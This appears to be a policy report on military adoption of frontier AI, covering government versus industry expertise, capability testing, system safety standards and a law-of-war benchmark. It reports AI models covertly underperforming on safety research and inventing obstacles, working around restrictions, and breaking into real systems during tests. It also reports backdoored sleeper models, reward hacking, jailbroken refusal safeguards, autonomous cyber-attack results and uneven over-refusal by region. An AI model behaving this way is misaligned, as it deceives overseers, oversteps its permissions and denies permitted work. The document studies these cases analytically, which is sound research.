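The committee's Republican majority accepted a text that came largely from Democrats. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so legal limits can evidently coexist with enthusiasm for buying AI. But the draft does not forbid using AI in nuclear targeting, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, although surveillance was one of the two issues on which the talks with Anthropic failed. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

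### Alignment research by the state

Some people who work on AI safety want the Pentagon to do its own alignment research and publish the results. They reason that a firm has a limited number of researchers and chips, so any it uses for alignment are unavailable for making its next model more capable. Campaigners who press firms to do more safety work are in effect asking them to fall behind their rivals, which may help to explain why firms and investors have become hostile to safety regulation. Government research would add to the total amount of alignment work without slowing any firm down. Every developer could use the published results, and outsiders could check them.

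CNAS shares much of this diagnosis. Developers have some reason to invest in alignment, since customers will not give important work to a model they cannot trust. But hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on having visibly better models, which makes it hard to divert staff and chips to problems that may arise later. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a developer is doing enough. CNAS wants federal research agencies, including the Pentagon's DARPA, to fund work that firms neglect. It also proposes exercises in which testers play a model working against its own operators. The testers would get the model's access, perhaps to email or computer code, and try to cause harm without setting off the controls.

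Other safety researchers reply that safety and capability do not compete for a fixed budget, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully is both safer and more useful. They also compare alignment with software security, which is hard to add to a finished product. On this view, safety researchers have to work alongside the people developing a model's capabilities, and a separate Pentagon laboratory would become involved too late.

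Experiments that CNAS describes support this reply. Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger and then do something harmful. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Other research found that models that learn to cheat the scoring during training, for example by passing an automatic check without solving the problem, may go on to sabotage and deceive in unrelated tasks. When researchers presented the cheating as acceptable during training, it no longer led to this wider misbehaviour. They could not have discovered that by studying only a finished model.

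A Pentagon laboratory could do useful work without a developer's training methods, such as running the exercises CNAS proposes, building monitors, and looking for hidden behaviour in models it buys or downloads. To improve how developers train their models, it would need their cooperation or enough computing power to train sizeable models of its own. The White House has already told agencies to prioritise research on reliability and steerability when Congress funds it, but NSPM-11 does not require them to publish that research. An agency that wants fewer refusals might also be keener to study obedience than restraint.

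Publishing discussions of misaligned AI also carries a risk. CNAS cites evidence that such discussions can make a model more likely to misbehave if they enter its training data. Developers can filter out this material, so the risk is a reason to publish carefully rather than keep the work secret.

### The facts in dispute

Who ought to set the limits on military AI is a political question that no experiment will settle. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts:

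1. How much of the necessary expertise exists only in the firms? If government laboratories, universities and independent evaluators can already do most of the testing, an agency may need a firm's model without needing its judgement. If only the developer can trace a fault to its cause, the agency needs both.
2. Do commercial safety methods reduce the errors that matter in military work? Khlaaf and West expect little help from them. Results from realistic military tasks would be better evidence than general test scores.
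3. Would a narrower military model do the job better? A fair comparison would give both models the same task, put both under attack, and count the cost and time of building each.
4. What does waiting cost? The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. If a new model adds little to a mission, a few months of testing cost little.
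5. Can an agency keep control of a model after buying it? That depends on whether it can change suppliers, and whether anyone can detect an unapproved alteration or a broken limit on a classified network.
6. Do specialists from the firms bring independent judgement with them? Those who expect to return have a reason to be gentle with a former employer.
7. Will firms report their own models' faults to a customer? Joint testing would be worth far more if they did, especially for faults that the customer could not have found alone.

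## Where the most advanced expertise sits

How much expertise only the firms have depends on what an agency needs to know. Commercial developers are far ahead at training frontier models and employ the largest groups of researchers who study how to align them. But governments can test models to a high standard if they fund the work, as Britain does. Most system safety engineers work outside the AI industry, and the state controls nearly all the classified knowledge of weapons and threats.

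| Kind of expertise | Who has most of it | What the US government has |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | A few commercial developers | Large supercomputers, but few people who have trained a model at this scale |
| Alignment and interpretability research | The same developers, with smaller groups in universities and non-profits | Research programmes, with much of the work done outside government |
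| Capability testing | Developers, Britain's AISI and specialist evaluators | CAISI, which is skilled but small, and teams at the NSA and the national laboratories |
| System safety | Military, aviation and nuclear engineers | Long experience and its own standard, but a smaller operational test office since 2025 |
| Classified knowledge of weapons and threats | Governments | Nearly everything the country knows |

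Much of the evidence for the United States comes from the Institute for Law & AI, whose study of AI emergencies includes a map of the country's AI security specialists. Its researchers interviewed officials and outside experts, searched public records, and concluded that the overwhelming majority of technical AI expertise is outside the federal government.

They call their map of the outside experts a best guess, because companies are reluctant to reveal who works on what. The government knows little more about its own staff. Congressional auditors found in 2023 that the Pentagon had serious trouble identifying its AI workforce, and the institute's interviewees knew of no complete list of AI security specialists with clearances. Secrecy probably also hides some government expertise, especially at the NSA.

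### Training frontier models

Agencies are furthest behind in computing power. A model that a developer could train in one month on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take nearly 300 years to train on the 28 chips that US Central Command obtained in 2025, even if it fitted in their memory.

The Energy Department's laboratories are much better equipped. Lawrence Livermore has El Capitan, an exascale computer, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Oak Ridge and Argonne also run very large machines. But these computers are needed for scientific research and nuclear weapons simulations, and a long training run would take time away from that work. The laboratories would also need people who have trained a very large model before and know what to do when a run goes wrong halfway through.

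In NSPM-11 the White House ordered a "compute roadmap", a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power for advanced AI. Horizon reports that the White House's science and budget offices lead this work, with help from the Pentagon and the Energy Department. The Energy Department is also supposed to commission new high-security computing centres and an AI test range for national security uses.

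In June 2026 these had been assigned, but the facilities did not yet exist. The roadmap is meant to let agencies run advanced models, not train them, so even if it succeeds completely, the agencies will still depend on others to make them.

Developers also see their own models before anyone else does. By early August 2026 OpenAI had tested a forthcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber attack. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI unveiled the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, so its staff had these test results about a month, and possibly longer, before the public could see the finished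 model.

An agency that relied on open-weight models would be further behind. AISI compared the cyber skills of leading models and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Adding the month of access that developers' own staff have before release would put an agency with only downloaded models perhaps five to eight months behind them in this one skill. The gap could widen again, since AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

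Half a year matters a great deal to an agency defending its networks against the newest models. It may matter much less to the army staff using the convoy assistant, because bridges and trucks change slowly and a slightly older model could be good enough.

### Alignment and interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study how the calculations inside a model produce its answers. If the convoy assistant kept choosing weak bridges, they might find out whether it misread the weight limit on the map or read it correctly but failed to use it, two faults that need different repairs.

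Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other frontier firms employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That figure combines several firms and specialisms, and does not measure how much computing power the researchers get. Unlike outsiders, these researchers have the advantage of working with the newest systems every day.

Universities and non-profits also have advanced expertise. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley have strong groups working on interpretability, robustness and formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as specified). Non-profits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI study alignment and control (limiting the damage a model could do if its alignment failed). The institute notes that these groups often take up questions that firms neglect, such as how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.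 Open-weight models help them because much interpretability work requires access to the weights.

The Pentagon's main contribution comes through DARPA, its agency for speculative research. DARPA's AI Next programme funded many kinds of basic AI research. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is closer to military needs, since it aims to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems in operational conditions. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran a programme on hidden backdoors in models, TrojAI, which was due to finish in 2025. IARPA also planned further work on language models and cybersecurity. Horizon also cites AI Forge, a DARPA initiative with the National Science Foundation, as an example of work on robustness and control.

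These programmes show that the state can set its own research agenda, including on questions that matter more to an army than to a software company. But DARPA mostly pays universities and companies to do the research. When a programme ends, the government has the results, while many of the people who know how to extend them work elsewhere.

### Capability testing in the United States

CAISI had just over 20 staff when the Institute for Law & AI surveyed it in 2025. One of the institute's interviewees considered it the government's leading group for assessing AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

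CAISI has much less money than its duties require. It has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. For 2027 the White House requested $27 million, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

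The Institute for Progress reached its much higher figure of $84 million by listing the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives CAISI and estimating the staff each would need. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at AISI and similar bodies. The costs break down as follows:

| Part of the estimate | Cost a year |
|---|---|
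| Bringing frontier AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Management, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing power | About $32 million |

The institute assumed a salary of $195,200 for every member of staff and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, which comes to about $350,000 a person. It added 10 per cent to the staff bill for overheads. It then added 10 per cent of the combined staff and overhead total for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing power. Working backwards from $84 million gives about $65 million for staff, enough for roughly 185 people, and less than $6 million for computing power.

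The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many people the tasks require. The institute campaigns for a bigger CAISI, but some of its assumptions keep the staff count down. It expects other agencies to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and it assigns few people to measuring general ability, which firms already do well. It also estimated that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million. This version could run basic tests for the main dangers but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners.

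In June the House science committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, House rules capped the funding it could authorise at $20 million, less than even the limited version would cost. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have allowed $100 million.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a director who lost the job within days of starting in April, a successor who resigned after a few months, and an acting director who also runs CAISI's parent agency. Former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will politicise CAISI's findings, although others think it could bring more attention and money.

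Expertise has little effect if decision-makers ignore it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration restricted foreign access to them, and Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. Senior officials and outside advisers close to the president had more. A bigger budget would not by itself give CAISI's evaluations more influence.

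Other parts of the government can test models too, and so can private firms. The NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon. The national laboratories have scientists who study AI's implications for national security, and they have access to some of OpenAI's models. One of the Institute for Law & AI's interviewees thought the laboratories had more expertise than people generally realise. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, made through a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry.

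The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no single federal institution combines enough money, freedom and skilled people, and proposes a new federally funded research centre under the Commerce Department. The centre might avoid some of the government's pay and hiring rules, but it would also compete with CAISI and the existing laboratories for the same few specialists.

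### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is the best evidence that a state can keep up with the firms in testing. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and what it calls "priority access to top models". Its parent ministry, DSIT, says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

Two published comparisons with CAISI suggest that AISI receives between $80 million and $90 million a year, about what the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs. The Associated Press counts only CAISI's $10 million from Congress and puts it at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer includes the loan and says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

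The money seems to produce results. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. The comparison may be unfair to the Americans, who could have reported weaknesses privately.

AISI's most demanding published test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that measures whether a model can carry out a complete cyber attack by itself. AISI had built weaknesses into its earlier networks for models to find. For Zero Energy, its staff planned the defences against likely threats, had the design reviewed for security, and deliberately left no way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The work took five months. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security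 company SpecterOps helped to build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI then set three OpenAI models to attack it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row is strong evidence, even from so few runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 per cent, it would manage twelve in a row only about one time in 20. AISI's staff also saw the two newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which they had not seen in earlier networks.

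The test was easier than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, covers a different set of tests, on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the challenges that Irregular rated "Hard", compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, like AISI, therefore found the newer model much stronger, though neither model solved any challenges in Irregular's top category, "Elite".

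AISI can no longer say the same of Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last much longer. AISI can still compare models by how quickly and cheaply they break in, but it needs a harder network to find the limits of the best ones. The twelve runs with GPT-6.2 Astra probably cost only about $2,000 in model time, whereas a replacement network could take specialists several more months to build. A state that wants to keep testing the most advanced models has to keep paying those specialists, which supports the Institute for Progress's decision to put most of its $84 million into staff.

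AISI also depends on the firms. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the public release, and could test it with the safeguards off only because OpenAI cooperated. Some of its senior staff gained their expertise at the companies whose models they now test, as Christiano did before joining CAISI. AISI has shown that a state can judge a frontier model for itself, but it had to bring in people from outside and negotiate access to do so.

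Its success is also partly due to the subject. In cybersecurity, the state already had experts at the National Cyber Security Centre, and a test can give a clear result because the attacker either gets into the network or does not. To test convoy planning equally well, a defence ministry would need military engineers to compile a set of test problems, using maps, bridges and loads, with known correct answers.

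### System safety

The firms have much less of an advantage in system safety, which military, aviation and nuclear engineers developed over decades. The Institute for Law & AI says that teams at frontier firms often cover every category in its list of AI security skills, including system safety. Khlaaf and West would probably disagree, since they accuse the firms of using the discipline's terms loosely.

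Safety engineers have to study the whole system in the place where people use it. For the convoy assistant, that includes the trucks, the bridges, and a tired officer checking routes at the end of a shift. The army knows far more about these than the model's developer does, even if the developer hires safety engineers, as OpenAI once did with Khlaaf.

The Pentagon reduced its own testing capacity in 2025 by halving its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of new equipment. Khlaaf, in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, took this as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster without the rigorous checks it had used since the 1980s. She added that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to award its four contracts with frontier developers that summer, although some experimental projects may not require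 such testing.

Khlaaf is a committed critic of commercial models in the military, and the size of an office is only a rough guide to the quality of its work. The armed services also run many of their own trials. But the number of testers limits how much evidence the Pentagon can collect. If checking one of the convoy assistant's routes against bridge records takes 15 minutes, checking the 3,000 routes needed to show a dangerous error rate below one in 1,000 would take 750 hours, or about 19 weeks for one person. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take one person about four years.

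AI firms could help write software to do some of that checking. They could not easily replace the test office, because it judges products for the buyer and the firms sell those products.

### Classified knowledge

Developers depend on the state for knowledge of weapons and threats. The three nuclear weapons laboratories also have specialists in chemical and biological weapons. The NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has both map experts and AI security specialists. It would be a natural place to look for someone who could tell when the convoy assistant had misread a map.

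A developer without weapons expertise may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. The White House has given the NSA a central role in testing. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Horizon reports that OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations instead. The NSA's AI Security Center is also advising on how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

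Few people understand both advanced AI and its military uses. Most people in the United States with doctorate-level AI training were born abroad, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and clearances normally require citizenship, so many of the researchers who best understand a model cannot see how the military uses it. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon tend to employ a higher proportion of citizens, especially in security jobs. The institute's interviewees said that experts in both AI and cybersecurity, or both AI and biology, were extremely rare. One thought the cyber agencies were particularly short of people who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity.

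Federally funded research centres come closest to combining AI expertise with security clearances. Many of their staff are already cleared. MITRE studies AI assurance and red-teaming, RAND studies how to protect model weights from theft, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory builds AI tools for the Pentagon. The institute doubts that these centres have enough specialists to meet the government's needs alone.

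A team can make up for some of this if it has time. The institute worries about emergencies, which would probably end before specialists from different fields learnt to understand one another. The army has longer to prepare a planning assistant for service. A map specialist, a safety engineer and a researcher from the developer could work together for months on unclassified examples, and cleared staff could then repeat the tests with real routes.

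### China

Civilian firms also make China's most capable models. Chinese companies built GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models that AISI found to be four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. So modelling capacity is concentrated in commercial firms in China as well as in the United States.

The weights are public, so any country's military, including China's, can use these models without a contract, though without one it would not get help from the developers' staff. AISI's tests did not measure how much of that help the Chinese military buys, or how well it checks the models before using them. But AISI did measure a gap of several months, at least for cyber skills, which weakens the argument that American agencies must have each new release at once to stay ahead of China.

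## Whether commercial safety methods suit military use

AI firms developed most of their safety methods for public products with millions of users. A defence ministry has to show that a system fails rarely enough for work where failures can kill. Bringing in the firms' safety staff will help only to the extent that their methods help the ministry do so.

### What the firms' methods do

Alignment training can improve a model's answers even to requests that the trainers never thought of. If they rewarded the convoy assistant for admitting uncertainty, for example, it might report that it could not read a bridge's weight limit instead of inventing one. But the training only makes bad answers less likely, so the army could not rule out any particular mistake.

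Developers judge refusal safeguards by how many attacks get past them and how many harmless requests they block. These figures don't measure how often an army's AI assistant misreads a map.

Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous skill at which a developer promises stronger precautions, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber attack. Testers look for the best that a model can do, so one that breaks into a network once in ten attempts counts as having the skill. Safety engineers look for the worst that a system can do, and would reject a bridge design that failed one time in ten. A developer can therefore test a model at length against its thresholds and learn little about its reliability, which gives some support to the AI Now Institute's complaint about how firms use the word "safety".

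Monitoring is the method closest to military practice because it continues after release and can catch faults that testing missed. It can cover a model's actions and written reasoning as well as its answers, but it can catch a fault only if there are signs of it in the data available to the monitor. For example, a monitor cannot distinguish a route over a weak bridge from any other route without data on how much weight the bridge can carry.

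### What a military safety engineer has to show

Military engineers work from the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882. The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which amends the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers record each of a system's hazards in a log that both the contractor and the government can see, along with the measures against it, the evidence that those measures work, and the decision to accept any remaining risk. An official with the proper authority must make that decision before the system exposes anyone to the hazard.

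The engineers then estimate how severe and how probable each mishap is. Severity has four categories, from negligible (minor injuries, or losses under $100,000) to catastrophic, which includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, and an appendix to the 2012 text suggests numerical bands as guidance. Severity and probability together give a level of risk:

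| Probability | Suggested band | Risk if the mishap could kill | Risk if the mishap would be negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Low |

The convoy assistant makes a dangerous error on one route in 1,000, and such an error could kill a truck crew, so the risk is high. The officer's check cuts the rate to one in 20,000, which lowers the risk to serious. To lower it to medium, the army would have to make the assistant and the check together at least 50 times safer still.

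The assessed risk also depends on whether the engineers count mishaps by route or by year. At 200 routes a day, one dangerous route in 20,000 means three or four a year. If they count by year, the mishap is frequent and the risk is high again. Programme staff have to write down the definition they used, so a reviewer can challenge it. A developer's benchmark score is harder to challenge in this way, because a percentage of correct answers doesn't measure how often users will ask such questions.

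Engineers also rank the ways of reducing a risk. Removing the hazard is best, followed by changing the design, adding a device that interrupts the accident, and adding a warning. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone when an accident could kill. The officer's check against a list of bridges is a procedure, so a program that rejected any route over a bridge too weak for the trucks would rank higher. Alignment training resembles a design change that makes an accident less likely, a separate program that screens answers resembles an interrupting device, and a written instruction telling the model to check every bridge resembles a sign.

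The 2012 text treats software separately because estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best". Engineers grade software by how much control it has and how severe a mishap could be, and the grade determines how closely they must examine it. If the software could kill someone before anyone could intervene, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They may leave out the design and code if the software only informs a decision that could lead to a death.

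A frontier model fits this scheme badly. Reviewers cannot read its weights as they would read code, the developer keeps much of the design secret, and interpretability research is not yet advanced enough to make up for this. The ministry therefore has to rely heavily on testing, and needs to know how much a test can prove.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks. If n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

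A model that passed all 136 scenarios in a test could therefore still fail up to about 2.2 per cent of the time (3/136). For a convoy assistant planning 200 routes a day, that could mean up to about four dangerous routes daily. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the start of the "improbable" band, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, equivalent to 41 years of convoy planning. At 15 minutes per route, one person would need about 400 years to check them all. Software could check most of the bridges, because the right answers are in a database, but it could not so easily judge whether an attack was lawful.

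A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 3.5 per cent for 136 scenarios. If the developer then corrects the model and runs the same scenarios again, a perfect score shows only that the correction works on those scenarios, so the testers need new ones.

These figures all assume independent trials, but trials of a language model are rarely independent. The same weights produce every answer, so a model that misinterprets one map symbol will tend to make errors on every map that uses it. If the army tests 136 routes, eight on each of 17 map sheets, and the model gets either all or none of the routes on each sheet right, the army has effectively run only 17 independent trials, and the bound rises from 2.2 per cent to about 16 per cent. Repeating one request a thousand times adds even less information, because it mostly measures the randomness in the model's answers. A published scenario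 and its solution may also have been in the model's training data.

The trials must also resemble real use, which an enemy can change in war. An opponent who finds a kind of forged map that fools the assistant will use it repeatedly, so the failure rate under attack could be far higher than the average on ordinary maps. The army would also have to restart the count with each new version of the model. If it changed models every three months, it would plan about 18,000 routes with each. Even with no failures, that would support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 6,000.

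Identical parts can fail together, so engineers back up one design with a different one. For the convoy assistant, a plain database of bridge limits is a better check than a second copy of the model, which would probably misread the same symbols.

### Language models and the law of war

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorised. Each model took the role of a commander and drafted a plan. Three experts in military law had written checklists for scoring the plans on matters such as human shields, protected sites and proportionality (weighing the expected military gain against the harm to civilians). Three AI models then applied the checklists and settled the legal questions by majority vote.

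| Model | Refused to answer | Recognised the legal limits | Complied with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini (small) | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
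| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Every model committed violations, of which 38 per cent involved disproportionate force and 27 per cent involved attacks on protected sites. Most violations seemed to occur because the model failed to identify that a legal limit applied. The three closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, generally erred in borderline cases. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, with no sign of identifying them as protected by law.

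Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model's readiness to refuse is "completely decoupled" from its compliance. Across all nine models, those that refused more also tended to comply more (the correlation is about 0.7), mainly because the small models did little of either. But GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied slightly less.

The pattern by region is better evidence that refusals do not reflect legal judgement. All three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any of the 13 scenarios from the former Soviet region, though the researchers considered them just as violent. Staff officers using such a model could get help with one region and none with another, for reasons unrelated to the law.

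Li and colleagues found that a model's setup affected its compliance. When models reasoned before answering, compliance rose by between 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points in the five models that could do so. Compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model can run on a laptop or in a vehicle, lowered compliance. Under the strongest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by three quarters, from 31 to 7.5 per cent, while the quality of its tactics fell by about 40 per cent. Li and colleagues compressed only the small models, but an agency that has approved a full-size model should test the compressed version separately.

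The scores are approximate. The AI judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71 per cent without them. Judging error may therefore explain the 3.5-point gap between the two best models, but the 37-point gap between the worst large model and the best small one is too big for that. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

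### How the firms' methods held up in 2026

In a test, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, developed detailed attack plans using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their refusal safeguards, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. A defence agency should assume that a determined insider could also get past such safeguards.

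Alignment training did not prevent a series of accidents during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the setting was real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

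Armies have a particular reason to worry about this fault because they train constantly in simulations, often on the equipment they would use in war. A planning agent that treated a real operation as an exercise could issue real orders. The break-ins required both a human error and a reckless model, the kind of combination that hazard analysis should uncover. A test network with no physical link to the internet would have removed the hazard however the model behaved.

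Anthropic moved towards that remedy. In October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fault that is harder to see. OpenAI staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research, and then compared its work on matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to improve AI capabilities, and about 10 per cent when it was safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially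 no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Silent underperformance is worse for a military customer than a refusal, because an officer who gets a refusal can find another way to do the job, but may act on an inferior plan without realising it is inferior. Having a developer train refusals out of a model might make silent underperformance more likely, though this is conjecture. An agency could check for it using OpenAI's method, by giving the model the same planning problem with a lethal purpose and with a harmless one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting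 a gap as large as OpenAI's, it would need about 490 independent graded items of each kind.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's overall argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the firm's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

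A safety assurance based on what a model cannot do gets weaker as models become more capable, and defence agencies want the newest models because they are more capable. METR was also considering catastrophes caused by misalignment, so its verdict would not indicate how often the convoy assistant picks a weak bridge.

### When a safeguard gets in the way

Refusal safeguards need more changes for military users than the firms' other methods do. A firm that serves the public usually cannot tell why someone is asking a question. If 100,000 people asked how to bring down a certain kind of bridge and ten of them meant to do it, refusing everyone would do little harm to the others and might save lives. But if 100 army engineers asked because they had orders to stop an enemy column from crossing, refusing them would delay a lawful task and prevent no crime.

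The army can find out who is asking, so it can tie each kind of help to a soldier's identity, role and orders, record every request, and have someone review the records. That should protect it better against a malicious insider than a general refusal would. It can keep some refusals, since a convoy planner does not need instructions on nerve agents. Li and colleagues did not test models with their refusals removed, so an agency that removes refusals should then retest the model's legal judgement.

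### What transfers to each kind of work

Most of the firms' methods suit military office work with little change, because staff who draft memos use a model much as civilian office workers do. But some office work has higher stakes than it appears to. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classified information, after a memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If one document in 100 were secret, a model that marked everything as releasable would be 99 per cent accurate but would expose every secret. Testers therefore need to count missed secrets separately from harmless documents that the model restricts.

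*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the procedures took effect on 8 September. The same model might write code for an expenses form and for a missile launcher, so for software too, the agency should set the level of scrutiny by where the code will run, whichever tool produced it.

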